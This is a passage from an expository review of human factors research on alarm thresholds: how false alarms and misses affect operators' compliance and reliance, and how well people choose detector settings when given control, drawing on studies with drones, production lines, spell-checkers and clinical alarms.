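False alarms clearly reduced compliance. Students with the false-alarm-prone alarm took four times as long to respond to a real alarm as students with the perfect one, and they went along with about a third of the false alarms. Misses did not reduce compliance. Students with the miss-prone alarm responded to every alarm they heard, as quickly as students with the perfect alarm.

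Dixon and colleagues measured reliance by joystick errors in the first seconds of each trial, before any alarm or failure. A student who trusted the alarm's silence would have ignored the gauge and concentrated on the ball. The average error was 182 in the miss-prone group and 243 in the false-alarm-prone group, compared with roughly 100 to 130 in the other two groups. So false alarms also drew students' attention to the gauge while the alarm was silent, even though that group's alarm never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms are worse overall because they harm both reliance and compliance, while misses harm only reliance.

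They offer three possible reasons for the effect on reliance. The frequent alarms may have been distracting. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses and often annoying, so they may have made the whole system seem faulty. Or students may have been reading the gauge in advance to judge the next alarm faster. This last explanation deserves more weight than it usually gets, because the alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials. A student who expects to check an alarm that often has good reason to start early, even without distrusting the silence. Although these students' attention had shifted, they responded to silence much as students with the perfect alarm did. When the alarm correctly stayed silent throughout a trial, they agreed with it 92% of the time, compared with 93% for students with the perfect alarm.

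The evidence that false alarms are worse is stronger for the gauge than for the joystick. The students' d′ and response times differed reliably between the two groups with imperfect alarms, but the difference in joystick error was not statistically significant. The groups were also small, with eight students in one and seven in the other after the researchers dropped an outlier.

Neither alarm was worth having. Students without an alarm had a d′ of 3.03, while each imperfect alarm had a d′ of about 1.4, after correcting the alarms' perfect scores the way Dixon and colleagues corrected the students'. Schuler describes a review by Wickens and Dixon of 20 studies, which found that a detector must be right about 70% of the time before it helps more than it hurts. The alarms in this experiment were right 60% of the time, so the results show what happens when people work with an alarm they would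 do better to switch off.

### Experiments in which false alarms did less harm

Wickens and Colcombe found that a lower threshold can help with both tasks. Student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target, as a stand-in for flying, and watched a display of nearby aircraft. An alert warned them when another aircraft was going to pass within three miles. Twelve pilots used an alert that made 10 false alarms and 10 misses in 80 encounters. Another twelve used one that made 16 false alarms and 4 misses. With the second alert, the pilots' d′ for detecting conflicts was 3.38 instead of 1.89, and their average tracking error was 245 instead of 274. (These figures combine the ordinary alert with a graded version that had an extra level for uncertain cases.)

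Part of the reason is that the lower threshold made alarms only slightly less accurate. By the counts for the ordinary alert, the share of alarms that were correct fell from 78% to 72%, while the share of silences that were correct rose from 71% to 82%. In terms of the model, the pilots had slightly less reason to comply with alarms and much more reason to rely on silence. There was some sign of a cry wolf effect, since responses were about a second slower when the tracking task was easy. Wickens and Colcombe think the delay may even have helped, because it is easier to judge whether two aircraft will come too close after they have flown a little further.

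They admit they can't fully explain such a large gain in d′. The comparison is between two experiments with different pilots, and the second alert was also slightly more sensitive, with a d′ of 1.54 against 1.33. They recommend a low threshold but warn against lowering it much further, because where events are rare, far fewer than 70% of the alarms would be correct.

Other experiments have tested whether false alarms are worse than misses when people can notice both equally well. In *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, Bartlett and McCarley (2018) had participants search simulated baggage, either alone or with a detector prone to one of the two errors. Earlier research had found that people use a false-alarm-prone detector less than a miss-prone one, even when the errors of both look the same. Bartlett and McCarley tried to repeat that finding and to test a possible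 explanation, that people agree more with a detector that shares their bias toward or against reporting targets. They used a points system to encourage some participants to report targets readily and others to hold back. Participants with the miss-prone detector responded faster when a bag contained a target, whatever their own bias. But there was no general difference between the effects of false alarms and misses on speed or accuracy.

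Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) also made the two errors equally noticeable in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*. Their 68 participants monitored simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid. Compliance was higher with the miss-prone aid and reliance was higher with the false-alarm-prone one, as in Meyer's original model. Both kinds of error reduced trust by similar amounts. Yamani (2025), one of the researchers, adds in the presentation *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* that the unreliable aids were right 70% of the time, and calls error rates of around 30% unrealistically high. Changes in trust accounted for the effect of errors on compliance but not on reliance. Someone may therefore start checking for problems while an alarm is silent without having lost trust in it, perhaps because its misses have made checking worthwhile.

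Students' trust in an automated mine detector fell over a session whether most of its errors were false alarms or misses, with no sign of a difference between the two groups. The 50 students searched 340 sonar images for underwater mines, with advice from the detector and from a supposed teammate in the next room, whose answers the experimenters had programmed. The detector was wrong about 31% of the time, with mostly false alarms for half of the students and mostly misses for the other half. Only the students with the miss-prone detector became more confident in themselves. They also trusted their teammate more, perhaps because they believed that people were finding mines the detector had missed. The students didn't learn straight away whether an answer was right, so they may not have noticed many of the false alarms.

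Schuler combined results from 22 publications in which people did two or more tasks at once with an imperfect detector. For each percentage point by which alarms became more accurate, people followed them without checking (compliance) about 0.74 points more often. For each point by which silence became more accurate, people trusted it without checking (reliance) 0.89 points more often. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so the analysis gives no sign that people are more sensitive to the accuracy of alarms than to the accuracy of silence. But it related compliance only to the accuracy of alarms and reliance only to the accuracy of silence, so it can't settle whether false alarms also weaken reliance, which is the main point in dispute.

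### Why the results differ

Differences in how busy the operators were explain some of the disagreement. In the eye-tracking experiment, pilots in every group caught every failure during quiet periods, and the groups differed greatly only when a failure happened while the pilot was inspecting a target. A pilot with nothing else to do can check every alarm and glance at the gauges between alarms, so whether the detector is biased toward false alarms or misses has little effect on how many failures the pilot catches. An experiment with an easy second task may therefore show little harm from either error.

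Operators' response to alarms also depends on whether they can check them against other evidence. Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues in a simulated chemical plant control room, where the share of correct alarms ranged from 10% to 90% across groups. When participants had no way to check, many of those with inaccurate alarms ignored nearly all of them. When participants could look at the underlying data, they left far fewer alarms unanswered, even when checking took more effort. They went back to ignoring alarms when their other task became more demanding. The cry wolf effect thus depends partly on working conditions, and an organisation can reduce it without changing the threshold by giving operators the means and the time to check.

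Operators who check the evidence ignore fewer alarms, but they respond more slowly. The drone pilots, for example, spent an extra seven seconds on the gauges. How long checking takes depends on how hard the evidence is to read. The first drone experiments used gauges with green and red zones, which a pilot could read at a glance, whereas the students with the joystick had to add up two numbers and compare the result with a range.

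Dixon and colleagues found that false alarms harmed reliance, and Jackson and colleagues did not. This could be because the errors differed in how noticeable they were. False alarms are easy to notice, while operators may discover a miss late or never. When Jackson and colleagues made the two errors equally noticeable, each mainly affected its own kind of dependence. However, this explanation rests only on comparing experiments that also differed in their tasks and error rates, and the earlier finding that Bartlett and McCarley tried to repeat counts against it.

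People's beliefs about what is at stake can change their behaviour even when the payoffs stay the same. *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, a 2016 conference paper by Wiczorek and Meyer, describes an experiment in which 72 students looked for the number 3 in a blurry picture of nine digits, shown for one second. A detector reported "target" or "no target". Students could answer at once or give up 2 points to see the picture for another three seconds. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10. Half of the students believed they were screening for cancer, and the other half believed they were sorting two types of tissue.

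The false-alarm-prone detector was right in 60% of its "target" reports and 80% of its "no target" reports. The miss-prone detector was right in 80% and 60% respectively, and a neutral one was right in 80% of both. A second look was worth the points if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points. This held in both stories, so the best policy was the same. Yet students with the false-alarm-prone detector took second looks more often than any other group in the cancer story and less often than any other group in the tissue story. The story made no clear difference with the other two detectors, and Wiczorek and Meyer don't know why.

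Students also checked "no target" reports more often than "target" reports, even with the neutral detector, where both were equally accurate. Wiczorek and Meyer take this as evidence that people are especially reluctant to miss something, which would make reliance easier to damage than compliance. They advise caution in interpreting the results. Schuler reports a similar result from an experiment by Gérard and Manzey. Participants followed alarms without checking about 25% less often when the share of correct alarms dropped from 90% to 70%. Reliance fell just as much when the share of correct silences dropped from 98% to 93%. If that holds generally, people may put up with many false alarms but start checking after only a few misses.

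The base rate has received less attention in these comparisons, although it limits how far the results apply outside the laboratory. Events made up about half of the cases in the joystick and digit experiments, which made the two kinds of error symmetrical. In the joystick experiment, 56% of the false-alarm-prone detector's alarms and 56% of the miss-prone detector's silences were correct. When events are rare, as they usually are in real settings, moving the threshold affects the accuracy of alarms far more than the accuracy of silences.

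In the running example, lowering the threshold from 2.0 to 0.5 reduces the share of alarms that are right by 40 percentage points but raises the share of silences that are right by only 2. By Schuler's averages, people would follow alarms without checking about 30 percentage points less often and rely on silence about 2 points more often. Even if people were as sensitive to misses as Gérard and Manzey's participants, reliance on silence would rise by only about 10 points. These estimates are rough because they extend results from common events to rare ones, but they suggest that in practice false alarms harm operators' behaviour more than misses do, even if people are no more sensitive to false alarms than to misses.

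### What is lost by minimising each error

A manager who wants as few misses as possible might keep lowering the threshold. Some people respond to about the same share of alarms as are real, which psychologists call probability matching. If 22% of alarms are real, they respond to about 22% of them. The operator in the running example might do this without being able to tell which alarms are real.

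| Threshold | Alarms per 1,000 cases | Share of alarms that are right | Events that set off the alarm (of 50) | Events the operator acts on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 340 | 14% | 47 | 6 |
| 1.0 | 193 | 22% | 42 | 9 |
| 2.0 | 47 | 54% | 25 | 13 |
| 3.0 | 9 | 86% | 8 | 7 |

When the manager lowers the threshold from 2.0 to 0.5, the detector catches nearly twice as many events, but the operator acts on only half as many as before. A test of the detector alone would show an improvement. The operator also makes more needless responses, about 40 instead of 12.

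Not everyone behaves like this. Schuler cites research in which some people responded to every alarm and others to none, and people who could check an alarm were less likely to go to either extreme. An operator who checks all 340 alarms would still act on 47 events, but would have to interrupt other work seven times as often as at a threshold of 2.0. If the manager lowers the threshold, the operator will therefore either ignore some alarms or spend more time checking them.

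Now suppose the manager raises the threshold to 3.0 because staff complain about false alarms. The alarms become believable, and the experiments suggest that operators will respond to them quickly. But the detector now misses 42 of the 50 events, so operators have to watch 991 silent cases to find those 42, and their other tasks suffer. The drone pilots with a miss-prone alarm spent more time on the gauges than pilots with no alarm, and found fewer targets on the ground.

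Operators may also lose practice in responding to alarms. *Characterizing Human Performance* (2021), a presentation from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, discusses analysts who assess alarms from physical security systems. If the only alarms they saw were for actual attacks, they might never see one. However, analysts who see many false alarms become biased towards deciding that there is no threat. According to the presentation, researchers have seen this bias in the laboratory but have seldom studied it in applied settings, except in airport security.

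A badly chosen threshold may also worsen how operators respond to other equipment. In a master's thesis, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (Jackson, 2026), participants monitored two simulated drones while managing a collision-avoidance aid. When one drone was unreliable, they trusted and used the other one less, even though it worked perfectly. If operators treat alarms the same way, a nurse who hears false alarms from one monitor all night may be slower to respond to the accurate monitor beside it, and whoever sets the first monitor's threshold should take that delay into account.

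## How well people set the threshold when they are given control

Few researchers have tested whether operators can find a good threshold themselves. In most of the experiments described so far, the experimenters fixed the threshold and observed how people coped with it. In two experiments published in 2010, Botzer and colleagues instead let people choose a detector's threshold and deducted points for the errors that followed.

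### A fault detector with an adjustable threshold

In the first experiment, 72 engineering students ran a simulated production line. For each product, a detector showed a red light if it found signs of a fault and a green light if it didn't, and the student decided whether to produce or discard it. The students had no other evidence, so their best policy was to follow the light every time. They set the detector's threshold by clicking on a bar at the start of each batch of 40 products, and they could change it after every tenth product.

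The screen showed students all the values needed to calculate the best threshold, but not the formula. These were the share of faulty products in the batch, either 15% or 85%, and the penalty for each type of error. In half of the batches, students lost 120 points for a miss and 50 for a false alarm. In the other half, the penalties were reversed. Correct decisions earned no points, and students who lost fewer points received more money.

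A third of the students also saw the predictive values of each threshold they tried, another third saw the hit rate and the false alarm rate instead, and the rest saw neither.

The table compares the students' average choices with the best settings, both given as the natural logarithm of β. Zero is the midpoint between the two curves, and higher numbers mean fewer red lights.

| Faulty products | Costlier error | Best setting | Choice with predictive values | Choice with hit and false alarm rates |
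|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Miss | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| 15% | False alarm | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 85% | Miss | −2.6 | −1.9 | −0.8 |
| 85% | False alarm | −0.9 | −1.7 | 0.0 |

Students adjusted the threshold to the fault rate, but not enough. Across all three groups, they set it 1.9 units higher when 15% of products were faulty than when 85% were, while the optimal difference was 3.5 units. They barely responded to the costs of the two errors. Swapping those costs should have moved the threshold by about 1.75 units, but they moved it by less than 0.5. With practice, they became slightly more responsive to the fault rate, but not to costs.

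The average loss per product was 8.67 points for students who saw predictive values, 9.87 for those who saw hit and false alarm rates, and 11.75 for those who saw neither. Only the difference between the students who saw predictive values and those who saw neither was statistically significant.

The hit rates in the paper imply that the detector had a d′ of 2.5, so we can calculate how much a student who always followed the light would lose under each set of choices.

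| Settings used in the four batches | Expected loss per product |
|---|---|
| Midpoint throughout | 9.0 |
| Average choices with hit and false alarm rates | 6.4 |
| Average choices with predictive values | 5.5 |
| Best settings | 4.9 |

Adjusting the threshold was worthwhile. Compared with leaving it at the midpoint, the average choices with predictive values achieved nearly nine tenths of the possible gain, and those with hit and false alarm rates achieved almost two thirds.

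The students in these groups lost over three points more per product than the table shows. Their individual choices varied widely around the averages. They also acted against the light on 5% to 10% of products, more often ignoring red lights when faults were rare and green lights when faults were common. Overriding 5% of the lights would add about three points to the loss per product. The scores therefore reflect how closely the students followed the lights as well as how well they set thresholds. An operator who chooses a good threshold but then overrides the detector can lose most of what the choice gained.

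### Two changes that call for the same adjustment

Botzer and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 57 students, to separate how people respond to fault rates from how they respond to costs. In the basic batch, 30% of products were faulty and a false alarm cost 2.4 times as much as a miss, so the best setting was 1.7. A second batch had the same costs but 85% faulty products. A third had the original fault rate, but a miss cost more than five times as much as a false alarm. The best setting for both was −0.9, so a student who weighed fault rates and costs correctly would have lowered the threshold by 2.6 units each time.

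Students who saw predictive values lowered the threshold by 2.9 units for the higher fault rate, which was slightly too much, but by only 0.9 for the change in costs. Students who saw hit and false alarm rates lowered it by 0.8 for the higher fault rate and 0.9 for the change in costs, about a third of the ideal amount in both cases. For the change in costs, their final setting of −0.4 was closer to the best setting than the 0.4 of the students who saw predictive values.

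People again scored best overall with predictive values, losing an average of 7.48 points per product, compared with 9.50 with hit and false alarm rates and 12.76 with neither. Scores were now significantly better with either kind of information than with none, but the difference between the two kinds wasn't significant.

### Why predictive values helped

With the threshold at its midpoint, this detector catches 89% of faulty products and passes 89% of good ones, whatever the fault rate. A student who looks at those two numbers has no obvious reason to move the threshold. But the predictive values at the same setting are unequal. When 15% of products are faulty, 98% of green lights are right but only 60% of red lights are. A student who finds 60% too low will raise the threshold, which is the correct response when faults are rare.

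After the second experiment, the researchers asked the students how they had chosen their settings. Many said they had looked for one that gave about 95% confidence in one kind of result and about 85% in the other. The average choices fit this account fairly well. When 15% of products were faulty, students who saw predictive values chose settings at which about 95% of green lights and 82% to 84% of red lights were correct. When 85% were faulty, the two figures were roughly reversed. Students who saw hit rates similarly kept both the share of faults caught and the share of good products passed at roughly 80% or more.

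The students' rule takes little account of which error is more serious. Suppose 15% of products are faulty and misses are the more serious error. At the best setting, 28% of red lights are false, which is worth accepting to catch more faults. The students wouldn't accept that many false alarms and set the threshold too high. When 15% of products are faulty but false alarms are more serious, the best setting catches only 58% of faults. The students who saw hit rates chose a setting that caught 78%. In both cases they seem to have rejected the best setting because one of the numbers on the screen looked bad.

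The researchers suggest that 95% may have appealed to these students because they had all taken statistics courses, where a 5% chance of error is the usual standard. Other people might aim for a different figure, but anyone who wants both numbers on the screen to look good will have the same trouble with costs.

Ignoring the penalties for errors did fairly little harm in the experiments. In the first one, neither error's penalty was more than 2.4 times the other's, so a student who followed the base-rate rule perfectly and ignored the penalties would have lost 5.6 points per product, only an eighth more than the smallest possible loss. In the running example, where a miss does as much harm as 20 false alarms, the same rule more than doubles the harm.

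Predictive values could mislead people when events are rare. Botzer and colleagues point out that if fewer than one product in 1,000 is faulty, people who want at least 80% of alarms to be right will choose an extremely high threshold and catch very few faults. With a detector as good as theirs and a fault rate of one in 1,000, they would catch about 4% of faults. Events are more common in the running example, with a base rate of 5%, but an operator who insists that 80% of alarms be right still needs a threshold of 2.75 and misses 39 of the 50 events. If a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, the best threshold misses 8. The researchers recommend predictive values only when events aren't very rare, which excludes many safety alarms.

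The results exclude six of the 129 students because their thresholds were far from the rest of their group. In the first experiment, this meant that the student had left the threshold at one end of the scale for a whole batch. The researchers took this as a sign that these students weren't involved in the task. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of how people reason about thresholds, but it makes user control look better than it should, since some people in any workplace will also pay no attention to a setting.

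### Wrong moves that cost little

Botzer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Lehto, Papastavrou and Giffen (1998) compared people who adjusted a warning threshold themselves with people whose system set the optimal threshold automatically. The two groups performed almost equally well in an event detection task, but those who adjusted the threshold themselves moved it in the wrong direction about 30% of the time, judged against the setting with the highest expected value.

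Both findings can be true because performance changes slowly near the best threshold. In the running example, a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms and the threshold is at its best value of 0.97. If the base rate rises from 5% to 7%, the best threshold falls to 0.80. An operator who makes that change has harm equal to 358 false alarms per 1,000 cases, and one who does nothing has 367. An operator who moves the threshold by the same amount in the wrong direction has 393, about 10% more than with the correct change. If seven adjustments in ten go the right way and most of the others are small, the average result can be very close to the optimum.

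Counting adjustments by direction does not distinguish small errors from large ones. If the base rate in the example jumps to 30%, the best threshold falls to about −0.07, where the harm is 485. An operator who leaves the threshold at 0.97 has harm of 1,025, and moving it in the wrong direction would be far worse. The 1998 result is therefore reassuring about everyday adjustments to modest changes, but less so about a sudden change in conditions. Participants would also find it easier to match the automatic system if they could see some of the evidence themselves, because their own judgement can make up for part of a badly set threshold.

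Botzer and colleagues advise designers to calculate thresholds and set them automatically wherever possible, because manual settings are likely to be far from the best ones. The settings in their experiments were, but the losses from the average settings were smaller than that suggests. In the cases they tested, people who adjusted the threshold imperfectly still did better than they would have with a threshold fixed at the midpoint. The argument for automatic setting is strongest when costs put the best threshold far from the midpoint, because people adjust least for costs. However, an automatic system can account for costs only if someone has entered them.

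### When the best setting depends on the user

The students on the production line had no evidence of their own, so the same threshold was best for all of them. When people can also judge the evidence themselves, the best threshold may differ from person to person. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, tested this with a simulated spell-checker. The experimenters set the threshold, so the study tested which settings helped participants and which they liked, but not how well participants could find a setting themselves.

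Forty-seven people each corrected two easy passages and two difficult ones, using a spell-checker that highlighted suspected misspellings in red but suggested no corrections. The experimenters presented its two versions as different tools. In an easy passage with 13 misspelled words, the low-threshold version highlighted all 13 and also 9 correct words. The high-threshold version missed 6 of the misspellings and highlighted 3 correct words. Each version therefore made nine errors in the easy passage, and each made twelve in a difficult one.

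On average, the threshold made little difference to how many errors people left. They left 6.8 errors in an easy passage with the low threshold and 7.5 with the high one, and 11.6 and 12.0 in a difficult passage. But the effect depended on the editor's skill. In easy passages, the better half of the editors left 30% fewer errors with the low threshold than with the high one, while the weaker half did better with the high threshold. In difficult passages, the weaker editors did better with the low threshold, and the better editors did about equally well with both.

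The evidence for this pattern is mixed. Gadala and colleagues sorted people by the number of errors they left in the four passages, the same errors used in the comparison. When they measured spelling ability with a separate dictation test, the link between ability and the better threshold in easy passages wasn't statistically significant. But the combined effect of ability, threshold and difficulty was significant in three of four analyses.

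It would also have been hard to predict, as Gadala and colleagues show with a thought experiment about collision warnings in cars. Novice drivers might need a lower threshold than experts because they miss more dangers, while experts would only learn to ignore the extra alarms. But novices might instead need a higher threshold because a false alarm may make them brake suddenly, while experts can stay calm. Researchers have documented the effects behind both arguments, but only a trial with real users would show which effect is larger, and the answer might be reversed on a wet road.

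At the end of the spell-checking experiment, 35 people said which version they preferred. They weren't significantly more likely to choose the one with which they had made fewer errors. People chose no better if they were good spellers or if the version made a large difference to their performance. With only 35 answers, the test could have missed a modest tendency to choose well, but it would probably have detected a strong one.

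People had used each version for only two passages, so they had little basis for choosing. Gadala and colleagues suggest that frequent feedback might help users choose, but say nobody has shown this conclusively. The production-line experiments give a reason to doubt it. Those students learned the result of every decision at once, saw their running total, and could reset the threshold after every ten products, yet they still didn't learn to respond properly to costs. However, ten products is a small sample. With 15% faults, a block contains an average of 1.5 faulty products, so the points lost in one block are a poor measure of how good the setting is.

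### What people prefer, and what having a choice does for them

A threshold control can make people more accepting of a detector even when the control does nothing. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, studied an email assistant that highlighted sentences that seemed to request a meeting, which users could click for a shortcut to add the meeting to their calendar. Some participants saw a slider that ran from fewer detections, with some requests missed, to more detections, with some false ones.

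In the first study, 87% of those who saw the slider moved it from its default position. They also felt more in control than the others, with an average rating of 5.6 out of 7 compared with 4.7. The study ended before anyone used the assistant at the setting they had chosen.

In a second study, 325 people handled 20 emails with the assistant's help. The experimenters assigned each person at random to one of two versions, and the slider had no effect on which one they got. Both versions got 10 of the 20 emails right. One made 8 false alarms and 2 misses, and the other made 2 false alarms and 8 misses.

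Kocielnik and colleagues found that people preferred the version with more false alarms and fewer misses, the opposite of what the researchers had expected and many designers assume. People who used this version estimated that it was right about 71% of the time, compared with 58% among those who used the miss-prone version. They were also more willing to use their version, even though 8 of its 13 highlights were wrong. The researchers think this is because misses create more work than false alarms. A person can ignore a false highlight, but has to read more carefully and enter the meeting by hand when the system misses a request.

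Seeing the slider beforehand made people less disappointed with the miss-prone version. Willingness to use it fell by 0.17 points on a seven-point scale among the 18 people who had seen only the slider, and by 0.81 among the 23 who had received no preparation. With the false-alarm-prone version, which disappointed people less, the slider made no clear difference. A gauge that showed the assistant's 50% accuracy had a similar but weaker effect, though the difference wasn't significant. The slider may therefore have helped partly by warning people to expect errors. When the researchers pooled the slider with the other forms of preparation, they found no effect on how accurately or quickly people handled the emails. Users may therefore welcome a threshold control without getting better results from it.

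In *Using warning systems with adaptable thresholds*, Wiczorek and Zirk (2019) used a simulated computer-security task to compare people who could choose their warning system's threshold with people whose system had a fixed low threshold. Those who could choose trusted the system more, accepted it more readily and found the work less demanding. They also complied with more alarms and performed better.

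Most participants preferred high thresholds, however, so the benefit of choice is hard to isolate. A higher threshold makes alarms more believable, which by itself should increase compliance, so people given a fixed high threshold might have done just as well. An experiment could settle this by giving each person in a second group a threshold chosen by someone in the first. The study is still good evidence that users can improve on a conventional low threshold in a task like this one, whether or not choosing itself helps.

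Wiczorek and Zirk also found that people who were more inclined to take financial risks chose higher thresholds, but they found no such link with any other personality trait they measured. In a workplace where everyone uses the same detector and a given error does the same harm, this would be a source of error, because people more willing to take financial risks would accept more misses for reasons unrelated to the job. Wiczorek and Zirk recommend adjustable thresholds for less safety-critical uses such as computer security.

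People thus preferred more alarms in the email task and fewer in the security task. How much trouble a false alarm causes the user may explain much of this difference, and a small study of sleep recordings fits that explanation. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reports the views of eight users of an AI system that marks arousals, brief disturbances of sleep, in overnight recordings. Three thought the system's low threshold was right, four wanted a higher one and one wanted a lower one. Those who wanted a higher threshold said that false marks slowed them down, and one would rather add a few missed arousals than delete many false ones.

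Such preferences are a good guide to how much trouble a false alarm causes, because the user has to clear it up. They are a poorer guide to the harm caused by a miss. The user who wanted to draw in the missed arousals would first have to notice them, and a patient whose arousals go unnoticed has no say in the setting. If users choose thresholds mainly by how much trouble each error gives them, they will tend to set the threshold too high when misses harm someone else.

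Six of the eight users didn't want a slider, although five of them wanted a different threshold. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* suggests offering two or three vetted presets instead. Presets would rule out the most extreme settings, such as those of the students who left the threshold at one end of the scale, but still let users correct a default that doesn't suit their work. A system could also ask users only whether they want more or fewer alerts. In *REsCUE* (2019), which alerts professional coaches to changes in a client's behaviour, the coach's smartwatch shows a "more" and a "less" button with each alert. "More" lowers the threshold and "less" raises it. This may suit people who generally know which way to move a threshold but not how far, although a coach who presses "less" after each annoying alert could gradually silence the system.

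Letting people choose other features of automation doesn't always help either. In *Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* (2019), people performed detection tasks better when the experimenters assigned them a fixed level of automation than when they could choose one.

### Simulated and real missions

The evidence on missions is indirect, because the experimenters chose the detector's output bias in the drone and mine-hunting simulations described earlier. *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* reports an experiment in which people and a detector searched for military targets in a drone simulator. The experimenters again controlled the threshold, and they told participants which of two tasks to put first. Compliance and reliance partly explained the effects of moving the threshold. Even a detector that was right only 60% of the time improved performance, perhaps because the targets were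 very hard to identify without help.

Changing priorities are one of the better reasons to let an operator move the threshold during a mission. When another task becomes urgent, each false alarm does more harm. The experiment changed people's priorities, but the experimenters set the threshold, so it doesn't show whether operators would have raised the threshold at the right moment or remembered to lower it afterwards.

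Some simulations already include the settings that such a test would need. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), one operator supervises several drones searching for people, for example after an earthquake. The settings for each scan are the drone's speed, its altitude and two confidence thresholds for the image detector. If the detector's confidence exceeds the higher threshold, the drone stops and alerts the operator, who has to approve the suspected target. A false alarm therefore takes up the drone's time as well as the operator's.

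Robot teams in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency, faced the same trade-off underground. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) describes 16 missions in which robots searched for objects and a human operator reviewed every detection before submitting it. The detectors had to work in unfamiliar places, where they needed a low threshold to find enough objects and so produced many false alarms. For the final event, the team from CSIRO Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, kept the threshold low but had the robots track the position of each detected object. This greatly reduced the number of reports that reached the operator, without the additional misses that a higher threshold would have caused.

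## What an operator must know to choose the right setting

The students on the simulated production line could see the fault rate and both penalties on the screen, and they still chose settings some way from the best. Most operators have less information. A nurse who widens a heart-rate limit doesn't know how many patients on the ward will deteriorate this month, or how many of them the monitor would miss at the new limit.

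Meyer and Sheridan asked when users can set an alarm's threshold correctly. According to their analysis, users struggle to work out the correct setting, especially because they react strongly to false alarms. They also struggle to collect the information that the choice requires. Meyer and Sheridan conclude that users often can't identify the best setting and so are unlikely to choose an adequate one. They want designers to analyse both difficulties before deciding how far to involve users.

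### Why the correct setting is hard to work out

An operator must know how false alarms will affect their own responses, as well as every number in the formula. If a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, the formula gives a threshold of 0.97 for the running example, but it assumes that someone responds to every alarm. The probability-matching operator described earlier responds to about the same share of alarms as are real. For this reason alone, the best threshold for that operator is about 2.0, which is about one standard deviation higher. The harm from errors at that threshold equals 743 needless responses per 1,000 cases, compared with 849 at a threshold of 1.0.

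To find that setting, operators would have to predict how they will behave after months at a threshold they haven't tried. A wrong prediction can lead them to choose a much more harmful setting. If the same operator starts responding to every alarm, a threshold of 2.0 does as much harm as 522 needless responses, compared with 309 at 1.0.

Reacting strongly to false alarms can also distort the choice of setting more directly. Someone who has just walked down the corridor for the fifth false alarm of the night has fresh evidence of false alarms and probably none of misses.

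### Who could know each input

The information that the choice requires is usually spread across an organisation.

| What the choice requires | Who is best placed to know it | What the operator lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Whoever keeps records of confirmed events over many shifts or sites | Enough events to estimate it from |
| Hit rate and false alarm rate at each setting | The manufacturer, from trials, or the organisation, from stored readings | Experience of any setting but the current one |
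| Harm done by a miss | Managers, regulators and the people the alarm protects | Often any share in the harm |
| Harm done by a false alarm | The operator, who has to deal with it | Little |
| The operator's own skill | Someone who tests the operator on cases with known answers | A record of their own misses |

The best threshold depends on the base rate as well as on how bad each type of error is, so a manager who tells staff only that misses are 20 times as bad as false alarms has not given them enough information to set it. The same problem arises in science. Many philosophers argue that a scientist's values should affect how much evidence is enough to accept a claim, and Kaivanto and Steel (2019) use signal detection theory to show that setting this threshold also requires information about base rates.

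Manufacturers can measure error rates at several settings, as the glucose monitor trial did. But Gadala and colleagues point out that some alerting tools come with adjustable thresholds and no guidelines for choosing one. They mention a breast cancer detection tool that offers nine combinations of settings.

Skill is easier to measure in some jobs than in others. Gadala and colleagues think it feasible to record each radiologist's misses and false alarms. In their spell-checking experiment, people's ratings of their own spelling correlated with their scores on a dictation test, so people had some idea of how well they spelled. However, those who scored well on the test corrected more misspellings but were no better at leaving correct words alone. A single rating of skill can therefore hide the difference between someone's tendency to miss errors and their tendency to raise false alarms, and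 the choice of threshold depends on that difference.

In hospitals, the authority to change a setting is also divided. AAMI (2017), an American association for medical technology, reports that the number of alarms in one hospital depended heavily on the monitors' default settings, the limits at which physicians wanted to be notified, and how free nurses were to customise alarms. According to AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site run by a US government agency, fitting alarms to individual patients often takes a lot of coordination between clinicians and sometimes discussion in a policy committee. This is slow, but it brings together people who know different things relevant to choosing the setting.

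### What operators learn from experience

An operator who lacks these numbers can try to find the right setting by trial and error, but will notice false alarms more reliably than misses. Operators usually discover a false alarm within minutes, by checking it, but may discover a miss late or never.

Computer scientists call an extreme form of this problem "apple tasting", because a taster finds out about an apple only by biting into it. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2022) explains that in such tasks only a positive decision reveals the truth about the case, and therefore what a negative decision would have led to.

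Suppose the operator in the running example hears about only one miss in four and doesn't correct the tally for the rest. The tally then includes only a quarter of the harm from misses, so it is lowest at a threshold of 1.67 instead of 0.97. Raising the threshold from 0.97 to 1.67 reduces the tallied harm from 195 to 138 per 1,000 cases, so even a careful and honest operator would conclude that the change had worked. But the real harm rises from 309 to 415 per 1,000 cases.

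Even when operators get feedback on every decision, most of the errors they learn about can be false alarms. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals to pick out images of blast cells, which are often a sign of leukaemia. Blasts made up half of the images at first and a fifth later on. When participants learned after each answer whether it was right, both groups became less willing to call an image a blast as blasts became rarer, though the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group changed significantly. The researchers have suggested that people try to balance misses and false alarms, so they report fewer events when events become rare and most of the errors they hear about are false alarms.

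Raising the threshold is the right response to a lower base rate if the harm from each type of error stays the same. But someone who only tries to equalize the number of misses and false alarms will raise it whether a miss is as bad as one false alarm or 20. In the example, the two errors are equally frequent at a threshold of about 1.9, far above the best setting.

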